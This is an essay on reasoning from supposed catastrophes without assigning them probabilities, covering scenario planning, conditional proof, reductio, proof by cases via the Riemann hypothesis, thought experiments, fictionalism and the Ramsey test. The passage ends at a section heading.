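# Reasoning from supposed catastrophes without assigning them probabilities

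## What does it mean to suppose a catastrophe without believing in it?

To suppose something is to treat it as true temporarily, without believing it, to find out what would follow. People who prepare for disasters do this routinely. An emergency planner supposes that a dam has burst and works out which roads would be under water. A bank supervisor supposes that house prices have halved and works out which lenders would fail. Often neither says how likely the event is, and some planners decline to say even when asked.

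People disagree about whether supposing a catastrophe is a sound way to study it, partly because "suppose" has two senses. Someone who says "I suppose it will rain" usually half expects rain, but "Suppose it rains" implies no such expectation. Philosophers use the word only in the second sense, and they distinguish supposing from several similar attitudes toward a claim.

### Five attitudes

To believe a claim is to regard it as true. Most beliefs are ordinary and rarely come to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of believing that a coffee mug is on the desk. Someone who believes this is mistaken if the mug is in the sink.

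A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 (certainty that the claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). One standard way to measure it is through bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. A person can have a higher credence in a claim she doesn't believe than in one she does. For example, the holder of a lottery ticket may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open, yet believe that her son is at school with a credence well below 0.9999.

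Accepting a claim for practical purposes means treating a question as settled to get on with a task. A scientist may accept a theory, stop testing it and build her research on it while doubting that it is literally true. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting but not another, and that such acceptance is neither belief nor mere supposition.

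To imagine something is to represent it without having to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Alan Leslie invited children to a pretend tea party with empty cups. When the children saw one cup tip over, they imagined that cup as empty and the others as full. They drew the same conclusion they would have drawn about real tea, though children at such parties do not expect the table to be wet.

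Supposing involves less than any of these. A voter may suppose that a certain candidate wins the next election and think through what would follow for the economy, without picturing the victory party or feeling anything about it. Philosophers still disagree about whether supposing is a minimal kind of imagining or something separate. Richard Moran held that imagining tends to stir feelings and that supposing does not. Tamar Szabó Gendler observed that people resist imagining that something monstrous is morally right, yet can suppose it for the sake of argument. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft nevertheless class supposition as a kind of imagining. The dispute makes little difference to the logic of planning, but it may matter more for planners, who can start by supposing a disaster in one sentence and end up picturing it in detail.

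### What a supposition commits a person to

Supposing a claim does not commit anyone to any degree of belief in it. Swanson's example in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition* helps show why. A woman has some inconclusive evidence that it is raining and is wondering whether to take her umbrella. She first supposes that it is raining but she does not treat it as raining, in which case she will leave the umbrella behind and get wet. She then supposes that it is dry but she treats it as raining, in which case she will waste a little time looking for the umbrella.

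Someone can suppose that it will rain and, half a minute later, suppose that it won't. If supposing a claim required a credence above one half, their credences in rain and in no rain would add up to more than 1, which the rules of probability forbid. A lower threshold would fail too, because people also suppose things they give no chance at all, as when a mathematician supposes a claim in order to refute it. People can also suppose things they are sure of. Supposing a claim is therefore compatible with any credence from 0 to 1, so we can't infer how probable an official thinks a disaster is merely from her supposing it.

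Strohminger, in *Thinking About Supposition*, doubts that supposing something requires even a belief about its consequences. In her example, Peter supposes that it will rain tomorrow and concludes that the baseball game will start late. Amy supposes the same thing and may have no view about the game. Bence supposes it and forms no new belief. All three have followed the instruction to suppose that it will rain, so their supposing cannot consist in a judgement about baseball. Strohminger uses the example to challenge the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who wants to explain supposition entirely in terms of more familiar states such as belief, but she leaves open whether he has a reply.

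On the account that Swanson calls standard, a person who supposes a claim temporarily adds it to the things she treats as true, then reasons as she would if she believed it. She keeps using most of her other beliefs, because she could conclude almost nothing from the supposition alone. For example, planners might suppose that the power is out and conclude that the taps will run dry. They need no credence in the blackout to reason this way, but they do rely on a belief about how water pumps work, and that belief may be wrong.

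A harder problem arises when a supposition contradicts something a person already treats as true. Swanson sets such cases aside, but they include many supposed catastrophes. Planners ordinarily assume that the power will be on next month. To suppose a blackout, they must suspend that belief, along with the belief that shops will take cards, and keep as many of their other beliefs as they can. On the philosopher James Joyce's version of the standard account, they should make the minimum changes, but it is often unclear which changes those are. For instance, it may be unclear whether to suppose that the blackout comes with a warning. Supposing a storm is different from supposing a storm that everybody expects, just as the woman with the umbrella gets wet only if she did not expect the rain.

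### Scenarios and forecasts

Supposing a catastrophe in one sentence leaves much open, so planners usually write a scenario, which describes a possible course of events with its causes and effects in order. The word comes from the theatre and reached planning through Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the history retold in *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018), the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name, and Kahn liked it because it emphasized making up a story more than forecasting.

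Spaniol and Rowland collected more than 400 full and partial definitions of a scenario and found a good deal of agreement among them, though writers on planning have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Scenarios concern the future and the outside forces at work in it. They take the form of a story, and they should be possible and plausible. They also come in sets of meaningful alternatives.

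Unlike a scenario, a forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable something is, and the forecaster has to answer for it. If she says that the river will flood on Tuesday and it stays low, she was wrong, and also forecasting a drought would not have protected her. A scenario writer can describe both a flood and a drought without contradicting herself, and she hasn't made an error if neither comes. The preface to a workshop report from the IPCC (2023), the panel that assesses climate research for governments, likewise describes scenarios as resting on a coherent set of assumptions about things like prices and the pace of technological change, and as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

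However, the same preface calls scenarios plausible descriptions, as Spaniol and Rowland's definition does. Authors disagree on whether plausibility is a kind of probability. If it is, calling something a scenario already involves a rough judgement of its likelihood.

### An invented example: the solar storm

The following scenario is invented. An energy ministry supposes that a severe solar storm leaves its country without electricity for a month.

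An eruption on the sun throws a cloud of charged gas towards the Earth. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives stray currents through the long lines of the national grid. Transformers, the machines that raise and lower the voltage between power stations and towns, overheat. Some burn out, protective switches disconnect others, and within an evening the whole grid goes down. Hospitals start their generators. Taps run until the water towers are empty. The mobile network fails as the batteries in the masts run out. Much of the country's diesel is in tanks under filling stations whose pumps need electricity, so the hospitals send people out with hand pumps. There are few spare transformers, and the factories abroad that make them also have orders from neighbouring countries. Engineers reconnect the grid piece by piece, and the last towns get their power back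 at the end of the month.

The ministry's staff have said nothing about how likely any of this is. They can work on the same scenario together even if one of them thinks it will never happen and another is very worried about it.

### The dispute over leaving likelihood out

Some people think the staff are right not to say how likely the storm is. No modern country has gone through such a month, so any probability the ministry wrote down would be a guess, and people trust a guess more than they should when it is given as a number. On this view, it is better to suppose the storm happens and explore what would follow.

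There is good evidence for the complaint about guesses, and some of the best comes from researchers who want more quantification. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of hazards that might end civilisation or the human species. Of their sources, 45% relied at least in part on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, including every source on artificial intelligence. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. For solar storms on the scale of the Carrington event of 1859, a researcher named Love compared his estimate with a colleague's and could say only that the probability lay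 "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Beard and colleagues nevertheless think that the numbers are necessary. They argue that futurists may be content to map many possible futures, but anyone who wants to reduce these risks has to quantify them to decide which to tackle first and when to accept more of one for less of another. Attention and money are limited, and the ministry chose to study a solar storm rather than a plague of rats gnawing through every cable in the country, though a good writer could describe either in detail. Presumably somebody thought the rats too unlikely. If so, the ministry has already judged likelihood in picking its scenario, and leaving that judgement unstated makes it harder for others to correct.

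Those who prefer to explore can answer that likelihood is not the only reason for picking a scenario. The staff may have chosen the storm because it strains every backup system at once, so they would learn much the same from it if a cyberattack or a war caused the real blackout. This answer is fair, but it still assumes that some long blackout is worth preparing for. Published estimates vary widely, which shows that they are poor but leaves open whether a ministry can do without any.

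### Reasoning, selecting and acting

Part of the quarrel comes from running different claims together. To say that planners can work "without probabilities" may mean any of the following:

- They can reason within a scenario without having a credence in it.
- They can select which scenarios to study without having a credence in them.
- They can act on a scenario, by spending money or changing the law, without having a credence in it.

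Reasoning about a catastrophe may not require a probability, even if spending money to prepare for it does. For example, someone can consistently hold that a ministry can reason about a storm without estimating how likely it is, but owes taxpayers an estimate before it buys anything.

The claim about reasoning looks the safest. A hospital's staff can see that diesel is useless if the pump that delivers it has failed, whether or not they think the storm will come. The inference would be just as good if the storm were certain or impossible. But the staff choose which catastrophe to suppose before they start reasoning about it, so careful reasoning about the storm cannot justify that choice. They may be right about the diesel and still have spent a year planning for the storm when they should have been planning for floods.

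Acting on a supposition requires a different attitude from supposing. The supposition ends when the exercise does, but a ministry that has bought spare transformers has actually spent the money. It has moved from supposing a storm to something closer to what Bratman calls acceptance, which depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of a person who believes that a ladder is stable but does not rely on it until she has checked, because so much depends on it. Similarly, a ministry might expect the power to stay on but not count on it, because a month without power would be so bad.

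The woman with the umbrella had some evidence of rain before she compared getting wet with wasting a little time and decided to find the umbrella. Her reasoning seems to support the ministry's position because it includes no probability. But the same comparison would have sent her to look for the umbrella every day of the summer, even under a clear sky, and most people would say that she had ignored how likely it was to rain.

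## How do mathematics and physics reason from assumptions that nobody believes?

Mathematicians often suppose things they don't believe, and they have exact rules for what they may conclude. They reason in truth-preserving steps, which are inferences whose conclusion must be true if the premises are. False premises don't make such a step invalid, because validity only requires that the conclusion would be true if the premises were.

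Whatever a mathematician derives from a supposition still depends on it. To assert a result outright, she has to discharge the supposition, which means drawing a conclusion that no longer depends on it. She can do this in several ways.

### Conditional proof

The simplest way is to put the supposition into the conclusion, after the word "if". Plumer, in *Can literary fiction be suppositional reasoning?*, borrows a small example from the philosopher Luis Rosa:

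1. Suppose that Lucy is a feminist philosopher.
2. Then some feminists are philosophers.
3. Therefore, if Lucy is a feminist philosopher, some feminists are philosophers.

Line 2 depends on the supposition in line 1. The supposition is discharged at line 3, which means that line 3 does not depend on it. Someone who is sure that line 1 is false can still assert line 3, but the argument does not justify asserting line 2.

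Number theorists have worked like this on a large scale. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, apart from some that mathematicians understand well. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the same conjecture about a family of related functions, the L-functions. For generations nobody could prove either hypothesis, so mathematicians supposed them true and worked out what followed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, large parts of number theory and some results in computing hold on the condition that the generalised hypothesis is true. Even a mathematician who thought it false could accept all of these results, because they state only what follows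 if it is true.

Mathematicians may now be able to remove the assumption from many theorems that suppose the Riemann hypothesis is true. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. A Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), says the files also include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not for wider classes of functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof, and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted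 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it has not decided whether to pay.

If the proof stands, anyone who has shown that some result q follows from the hypothesis for Dirichlet's functions can now assert q. If somebody had refuted the hypothesis instead, her theorem would still have been true, but she would have learned nothing about q from it.

That last possibility raises an objection, because textbook logic counts "if p then q" as true whenever p is false. "If Paris is in Peru, the moon is made of cheese" comes out true, as does every other conditional about something that never happens, so it seems pointless to prove any of them. The usual reply is that a conditional proof shows how to get from p to q without relying on p being false, as well as showing that the conditional is true. Nobody can derive the claim about cheese from the claim about Paris in that way. The philosopher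 David Barnett prefers to change the account of "if". As Plumer explains, Barnett holds that "supposing p, q" is true when both parts are true and false when only the first is, and that nobody can evaluate it when p is false. Both sides can agree about Lucy even though they classify the finished sentence differently.

### Reductio ad absurdum

In a reductio, a mathematician supposes the very claim she wants to refute and derives a contradiction from it. A standard example is the proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction:

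1. Suppose that √2 is a fraction. Then √2 = a/b for some whole numbers a and b with no common factor, since we can always cancel common factors.
2. Squaring both sides gives 2 = a²/b², so a² = 2b².
3. So a² is even. Odd numbers have odd squares, so a is even too.
4. Since a is even, a = 2k for some whole number k. Putting this into line 2 gives 4k² = 2b², so b² = 2k².
5. So b² is even, and therefore b is even.
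6. Both a and b are even, so they have the common factor 2. But by line 1 they have no common factor, which is a contradiction.
7. Therefore √2 is not a fraction.

Line 7 discharges the supposition, so the mathematician asserts that line without an "if". It is the only line she keeps. There are no such numbers as a and b, so she has to give up lines 2 to 5, which look like discoveries about them, along with the supposition.

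The conclusion also depends on her other premises, including the fact that odd numbers have odd squares. If she had been wrong about that, the contradiction would have shown only that at least one of her premises was false, and it might not have been the one she set out to refute.

### Can anyone reason from the impossible?

√2 could not have been a fraction, so a reader of line 1 has to suppose something impossible. Dutilh Novaes (2015), in *Problems with reductio proofs*, finds this puzzling in two ways. The first is practical. She discusses a reasoner named Maria, who felt that a reductio required her to tell herself a lie and then believe it. People often reason from falsehoods, as when someone says that she would not be hungry if she had eaten a proper lunch. Investigators also unknowingly suppose things that are false. But a person who begins a reductio already thinks the supposition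 is false and makes it in order to refute it, which Dutilh Novaes thinks is much more awkward.

Her other difficulty is about meaning. On one popular theory, the possible situations in which a claim would be true determine what it means. There is no possible situation in which √2 is a fraction or in which some prime number is the largest, so on this theory the two claims mean the same thing. The proofs that refute them would then start from the same supposition, but they are obviously different proofs.

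A reader of Dutilh Novaes's post suggested writing "Suppose that √2 were a fraction", so that nobody seems to be asserting anything. Dutilh Novaes agreed that the ordinary wording is part of the problem. Her own solution to the practical difficulty is to treat a proof as a kind of dialogue in which one person grants a claim while another tries to refute it, so neither has to do both. She leaves the difficulty about meaning open, and says we need a finer-grained theory of impossible thoughts.

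A mathematician can check the proof without such a theory. To get from line 3 to line 4, she needs to know that an even number is twice some whole number. She does not need to picture a world in which √2 is a fraction, and it would not help her if she could. Her reasoning is coherent because each line follows from earlier ones. This answer explains why reductio works, but it is less successful at explaining what the person doing it has in mind, so I doubt it would satisfy Dutilh Novaes.

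### Saccheri and the strange triangles

A reductio requires a contradiction, and people sometimes mistake a shocking result for one. The best-known case comes from geometry. Euclid's parallel postulate amounts to the assumption that exactly one parallel to a straight line passes through any point not on the line. For two thousand years mathematicians thought this should follow from Euclid's other assumptions. In 1733 the Italian Jesuit Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove it by supposing it false.

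Saccheri drew a four-sided figure with two equal sides at right angles to the base. He showed, without using the parallel postulate, that the two top angles are equal. If they are right angles, the parallel postulate follows. So he supposed first that they are larger than right angles, and then that they are smaller, hoping to refute both.

Saccheri got a contradiction from the larger angles by using Euclid's assumption that a straight line can go on for ever. The smaller angles were much harder to rule out. He proved one theorem after another about them, for instance that the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees and that some straight lines draw closer together for ever without meeting. Finally he declared the supposition false because its consequences were "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". He conceded that this refutation was less clear than the one for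 the larger angles, and he tried a second argument, which contained a mistake.

Saccheri's reductio failed because there was no contradiction to find. In the nineteenth century Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai developed the geometry of the smaller angles as a subject of its own. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed how to model it inside Euclid's geometry, so any contradiction in the new geometry would produce one in Euclid's. Most of Saccheri's theorems were still sound, because he had proved conditionals about how triangles behave if the angles are smaller.

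Even Saccheri's successful refutation ruled out less than it seemed to. His contradiction came from combining the larger top angles with the assumption that straight lines are endless, so someone could keep the larger angles by giving up that assumption. This is the case on the surface of a globe, where "straight lines" are circles that return to where they started. A triangle there with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles, and the top angles of Saccheri's figure are larger than right angles.

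Outside mathematics, people still mistake a repugnant result for a contradiction. Plumer discusses the philosopher Mitchell Green's reading of *Brave New World* as a reductio. The argument starts by supposing that a society organises itself to maximise pleasure. Its people lose their freedom of thought, and life there would be intolerable to anyone who still had it. The conclusion is that the theory behind the society is wrong. But an intolerable society is not a contradiction. The argument needs a further premise, that a correct theory of happiness could not recommend such a society, and a defender of the theory can reject that premise.

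### Proof by cases

In a proof by cases, a mathematician shows that a result follows from each of two suppositions, and that at least one of them must be true. She can then assert the result without finding out which supposition is true. One striking example uses the generalised Riemann hypothesis and concerns a question Gauss raised in 1801.

Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we combine whole numbers with whole multiples of √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Mathematicians build such systems, the imaginary quadratic fields, from the square root of a negative number −d. Each field has a class number, h(−d), which measures how badly unique factorisation fails and is 1 when it doesn't fail. Gauss knew nine values of d with class number 1, the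 largest being 163, and believed that there were no others. He also conjectured that h(−d) grows without limit as d grows, so that each class number occurs only finitely many times.

Goldfeld (1985) describes in *Gauss' class number problem for imaginary quadratic fields* how mathematicians proved this second conjecture. In 1918 Edmund Landau published a theorem he credited to a lecture by Erich Hecke. Hecke had shown that if a certain L-function has no real zero too close to 1, then h(−d) is greater than a fixed constant times √d/log d, which grows without limit. The generalised hypothesis rules out such zeros, so it implies Gauss's conjecture. Bhand and Murty point out in *Class numbers of quadratic fields* that Hecke's condition is much weaker than the generalised hypothesis, but nobody could prove Hecke's condition either.

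In 1933, Max Deuring instead assumed that the original Riemann hypothesis is false, and showed that h(−d) is then at least 2 once d is large enough. In 1934, Louis Mordell strengthened this result by showing that h(−d) grows without limit under the same assumption.

It would be natural to think that Hecke and Mordell had settled the matter between them, since one supposed a Riemann hypothesis true and the other supposed a Riemann hypothesis false. But they were different hypotheses. The original might have been true and the generalised one false, and neither of them had covered that case. Hans Heilbronn closed the gap later in 1934 by showing that Gauss's conjecture follows if the generalised hypothesis is false. The whole proof then runs:

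1. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is either true or false.
2. Suppose that it is true. Then h(−d) grows without limit (Hecke).
3. Suppose instead that it is false. Then h(−d) grows without limit (Heilbronn).
4. Therefore h(−d) grows without limit.

Line 4 discharges both suppositions, so nobody had to say how likely the hypothesis was. A mathematician who gave it a credence of 0.99 had no better reason to accept line 4 than one who gave it 0.01. If Alpöge's proof stands, Heilbronn reasoned from a false supposition. His theorem is still true, though Hecke's half of the argument would now be enough to prove it.

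Stopple (2013), in *On the theorem of Conrey and Iwaniec*, calls proofs of this kind "ineffective" because they split on whether the generalised hypothesis is true. If it is false, the numbers in the theorem depend on the position of a zero that nobody has found and that may not exist. So mathematicians knew that the class number eventually stays above any limit, but they could not calculate when. In 1934 Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot showed that Gauss's list of nine was missing at most one entry. They couldn't rule out a tenth, though its existence would have refuted the generalised hypothesis. Alan Baker and Harold Stark ruled it out in the 1960s by other methods, but mathematicians had no general theorem they could calculate from until the 1980s.

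Mathematicians can get much more precise results by assuming a hypothesis that has not yet been proved. In 2004 Mark Watkins published a complete list of the imaginary quadratic fields with class number up to 100. *Bounds for the residue of Dedekind zeta functions under GRH and applications* (2026) extends the classification to class number 2,000 under the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

Some mathematicians object to line 1. Intuitionists hold that nobody may assert "p or not p" without a proof of one or the other, and in 1934 nobody had either. Most mathematicians reply that a precise conjecture is true or false whether or not anyone can tell. Intuitionists are right, however, that doing without such a proof has a drawback, since a proof of either case would also have given us the missing numbers.

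### Galileo's stones

Physicists use reductio too. Aristotle's followers taught that heavier bodies fall faster. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo supposed that they were right and imagined tying a large stone falling at a speed of eight to a small one falling at four. The small stone should slow the large one, so the pair should fall at a speed below eight. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it should also fall at a speed above eight. It can't do both, so Galileo concluded that stones of different weights fall at the same speed.

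Besides the supposition, Galileo assumed that weight alone determines how fast a body falls, and that two bodies tied together fall at a speed between their separate speeds. We can also derive most of his positive conclusion from these two assumptions. If two equal stones are tied together, the speed of the pair must lie between two equal speeds, so it is the same as that of either stone alone. Doubling the weight therefore makes no difference to the speed, and by adding more stones we can show that tripling it makes none either.

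A critic can attack the first assumption. In air, a body's speed depends on its size and shape as well as its weight. A large stone and a small one on a loose string settle at an intermediate speed, but a single ball made by melting them together would fall faster than either. Both of Galileo's predictions can be right, because they are about different arrangements of the same material. A defender can reply that Galileo meant to refute a rule about weight alone, and did. He also discussed air resistance at length, and meant his own conclusion to hold in a vacuum.

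That still leaves the question of whether a body's material affects how fast it falls. Suppose that, in a vacuum, lead fell faster than wood. A piece of lead tied to a piece of wood could then fall at some speed in between, without contradiction. Only an experiment could rule this out. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the moon, and they landed together. More recently the French satellite MICROSCOPE compared falling masses of titanium and platinum and found no difference down to a few parts in 10¹⁵.

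Philosophers disagree about how much Galileo learned without doing an experiment. James Robert Brown thinks Galileo grasped a law of nature by reason alone. John Norton thinks Galileo gave an ordinary argument with a colourful story attached, and could be no surer of the conclusion than of the premises. The example of the lead and the wood favours Norton, because the part of the conclusion that Galileo's premises don't cover is the part that needed testing.

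### The frictionless slope

Physicists also suppose things they know to be false without trying to refute them. To work out how fast a block slides down a slope, a student first supposes there is no friction. She then calculates that the block's acceleration is g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of a freely falling body (about 9.81 m/s²) and θ is the angle of the slope. For a slope of 30 degrees, this is about 4.91 m/s².

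By conditional proof, she can assert that if there were no friction, the block would accelerate at 4.91 m/s². But every real slope has some friction, so she can't work out the acceleration on a real slope by logic alone. She also needs to know how far the real slope differs from the frictionless one and how much the difference matters.

For a simple block, friction reduces the acceleration to g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ is a number that measures how rough the contact is. If the block is sliding on ice and measurements show that μ is no more than 0.02, the real acceleration is between 4.74 and 4.91 m/s². The student began with the false supposition that there is no friction, and she has discharged it by reaching a range that is true of the actual block. She was justified in doing so because she had the measurements and a formula that people have tested on real slopes.

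The same false assumption can work well in one case and be useless in another. On a slope of 30 degrees, ignoring this much friction causes an error of less than 4%. On a slope of 2 degrees, friction reduces the acceleration by more than half. On a slope of 1 degree, a block at rest may not slide at all, though without friction it would move off at once. The frictionless calculation would not reveal this, because its steps are the same on every slope and can all be done without a mistake.

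### Useful fictions

The philosopher Hans Vaihinger thought that much human thinking was like the frictionless slope. His book *The Philosophy of "As If"* is the classic statement of fictionalism, the view that people can reason with a body of statements as they would with a story, without believing it true. *Conciliationism and Fictionalism* (Hunt, 2018) explains that Vaihinger distinguished fictions from hypotheses. People mean a hypothesis to match the world and need evidence for it, but they justify a fiction, which they know doesn't match the world, by its usefulness. Economists use a fiction when they study a market in which every buyer knows everything, and so do jurors when they deliberate as if they had not heard evidence that the judge has excluded.

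Hunt infers that fictions, unlike hypotheses, need not compete with each other. Evidence that Elvis is alive is evidence against the hypothesis that he is dead. But one political scientist may learn a lot by treating politicians as if they wanted only to hold office, and another may learn a lot by treating them as if they wanted only money. Hunt also loosens Vaihinger's definition, which requires that a fiction be known to be false. He thinks it is enough that the person using it does not mean it as a claim about reality. A supposition about the future fits this version better than the original, since it may come true.

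An obvious objection is that usefulness is a poor guide to truth. Hunt says a fiction may be useful for guiding action or regulating emotions, among other things. A patient may sleep better by thinking of her medicine as harmless, but her doctor should not calculate the dose on that assumption. Vaihinger partly answered this objection by comparing good fictions to a calculation in which a mathematician deliberately introduces an error and later cancels it with an opposite one, leaving the result unaffected. But we would still need to check that the errors cancel, because a fiction can be useful even if they don't.

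Critics also ask why false assumptions should work so well, since physicists would be remarkably lucky to keep getting good predictions from assumptions with no truth in them. The student's fiction about the slope needs little luck to work, because friction on ice is small and has only a small effect at 30 degrees, and she can believe both of those facts.

### Field on mathematics

In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), the philosopher Hartry Field defended a strong version of fictionalism. He held that numbers don't exist, so "there is a prime number between 8 and 12" is strictly speaking false. He therefore had to explain how engineers can use mathematics, which on his view is a false theory, to reach true conclusions about bridges.

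His answer was that mathematics is conservative, meaning that adding it to a theory of the physical world yields no new conclusions about that world. Let N be a set of statements about physical things that doesn't mention numbers, let M be mathematics, and let A be another statement about physical things that doesn't mention numbers. If A follows from N and M together, then it already follows from N alone. Suppose a region has exactly two hospitals and each has exactly three generators, with none shared. We can multiply to conclude that the hospitals have six generators. But we can also express "exactly two" without numbers, as "there is a hospital, and a different hospital, and no others." We could derive the six generators from statements like that by logic alone, but multiplying is quicker.

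Most false theories are not like this. If we add "all generators run on water" to what we know about the hospitals, we get new conclusions about the hospitals, and they are wrong. Field argued that mathematics is different with a reductio, roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that A follows from N and M together but not from N alone.
2. Since A doesn't follow from N alone, the physical world could consistently be as N describes it with A false.
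3. But by line 1, N and M together rule that out. So M conflicts with a consistent description of the physical world.
4. Good mathematics is compatible with every consistent description of the physical world, which contradicts line 3.
5. Therefore, if A follows from N and M together, it follows from N alone.

The argument depends mostly on line 4. It is plausible, because we would be astonished if we could learn from pure mathematics alone how many generators there are. Field also supported it with a more technical proof that used set theory, which is part of mathematics. Critics accused him of relying on something he thought false. He replied that his opponents believe in set theory, so they should accept his proof that nobody needs it to reach conclusions about the physical world. In effect, he was supposing his opponents' view and reasoning from it.

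Other objections are harder to answer. Conservativeness only helps if physicists can first write down their theories without numbers. Field did this for Newton's theory of gravity, using points of space and the relations between them, but David Malament doubted that anybody could do the same for quantum mechanics. Stewart Shapiro pointed out that a number-free theory of space can be rich enough to imitate arithmetic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there will then be statements about space that people can prove with mathematics but not without it. Field's supporters reply that these statements are still consequences of the theory of space, in the sense that they hold in every situation the theory describes, even though nobody can derive them from it. On this reading, Field's claim is still literally true, but some proofs that use mathematics cannot be replaced by longer ones that don't.

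Fictionalists also face an old problem, which Skiba sets out in *Fictionalism, the Safety Result, and Counterpossibles*. They say that "2 + 2 = 4" is correct because it would be true if the story of numbers were true. But many philosophers think that if numbers don't exist, they couldn't have existed, which would make the story impossible. On the standard theory of such statements, everything would be true if something impossible were true, so "2 + 2 = 5" would be correct as well.

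Skiba replies that people don't reason about the impossible in this way. Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, which is impossible. Hardly anyone says that everything would have been true if he had succeeded. We give up only the laws of geometry that we have to and keep the other laws, including those of logic. The story of numbers may be impossible, but it breaks no law of logic. So anything that follows logically from a statement that holds in the story also holds in the story.

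This lets a fictionalist reason safely inside the story, but she also needs to draw conclusions about the real world. An engineer needs to know that her bridge will hold, not just that it would hold if there were numbers. To conclude that it will, she needs Field's claim that mathematics is conservative.

### Scientific models as fictions

Physicists can rarely make a claim as strong as Field's, because a model such as the frictionless slope yields new conclusions about physical things, and many of them are false. Some philosophers think that models are fictions in much the same way as novels. Roman Frigg, for example, compares a physicist reading a model's description to a reader playing a game of make-believe. Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, but readers can infer that Holmes has one. Similarly, the description of a frictionless slope does not give the distance the block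 will slide in three seconds, but anyone who knows some mechanics can work it out. "The block slides 22 metres" is then true in the model, just as "Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true in the stories.

Ronald Giere objected that this comparison is misleading, because scientists have to check their work against data and novelists do not. If measurements on the slope contradict the physicist's model, she has to change it or limit its use, but nobody asks Conan Doyle to correct his account of London. Plumer makes a similar point about historical novels. A reader can't tell from the novel alone what its author invented and has to consult a historian, whereas historians don't consult novels to settle disputes.

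Frigg and others can grant all this. They want to explain what scientists are talking about when they describe a block that doesn't exist, and they can add that scientists need a further reason to apply the results to real blocks. This reply seems right to me, but it means that calling a model a fiction doesn't justify the conclusions people draw from it.

Plumer's last example comes from Magdalena and Brendan Balcerak Jackson. A human cannonball has hurt himself by hitting the lighting rigs above the stage. He pictures the same flight with the rigs a little higher, sees himself land in the net, and concludes that he would have been safe. The Balcerak Jacksons think he can learn something this way, and he probably can, because he knows from many flights how his body moves through the air. Someone who had never been fired from a cannon might picture the flight just as vividly and be wrong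 about where she would land. A planner who supposes a disaster nobody has lived through is closer to her position than to his.

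## Can a scenario have probable consequences when it has no probability itself?

The consequences of a catastrophe are usually only probable, unlike the consequences of a supposition in a proof, which follow for certain. A severe solar storm may bring down the grid, or engineers may keep it running. An energy ministry might say that a blackout is 40% likely if the storm comes. It is less clear whether the ministry can say this while declining to say how likely the storm is.

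### Ramsey's test

In a 1929 manuscript, *General Propositions and Causality*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described how people argue about a question of the form "if p, will q?" Two people who are unsure about p add it hypothetically to what they already know, then argue about q on that basis. They settle how strongly to believe q given p, without having to say how likely p is. If p turns out to be false, those degrees of belief lapse. Philosophers now call this procedure the Ramsey test.

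In Ramsey's example, someone leaves a piece of cake uneaten because she thinks it would give her a stomach ache, and a friend tells her afterwards that it wouldn't have. They agree that she didn't eat the cake and that she feels fine, but they draw different conclusions from the supposition that she ate it, perhaps because only one of them thinks the cake had gone off. Similarly, two engineers who are sure that no storm is coming can disagree about whether a storm would burn out the transformers, and they can make progress on that question by inspecting the transformers.

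Nolan (2022), in *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, discusses a modern version by Timothy Williamson, in which we suppose A, develop its consequences by any suitable means (imagination, background knowledge, deduction), and accept "if A, then C" if we come to accept C. Nolan suggests that people may also work in the other direction, using conditionals they already accept to develop the supposition. Planners probably do both. An engineer who knows what stray currents do to transformers starts from a conditional, but someone imagining a city in its third week without power may have little to start from except the imagined scene.

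Nolan also distinguishes drawing a consequence from supposing something extra. If we suppose that London Zoo acquires a woolly mammoth, we can also suppose that it acquires a velociraptor, but the second doesn't follow from the first. Scenario writers can easily blur this distinction, because a consequence and an extra supposition both appear as the next event in the story. In the ministry's scenario, the taps running dry is a consequence of the blackout, because the pumps need electricity. If the writer added a hard frost in the second week, that would be a further supposition, and any deaths from cold would depend on both the blackout and the frost.

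### "If it is so" and "if it were so"

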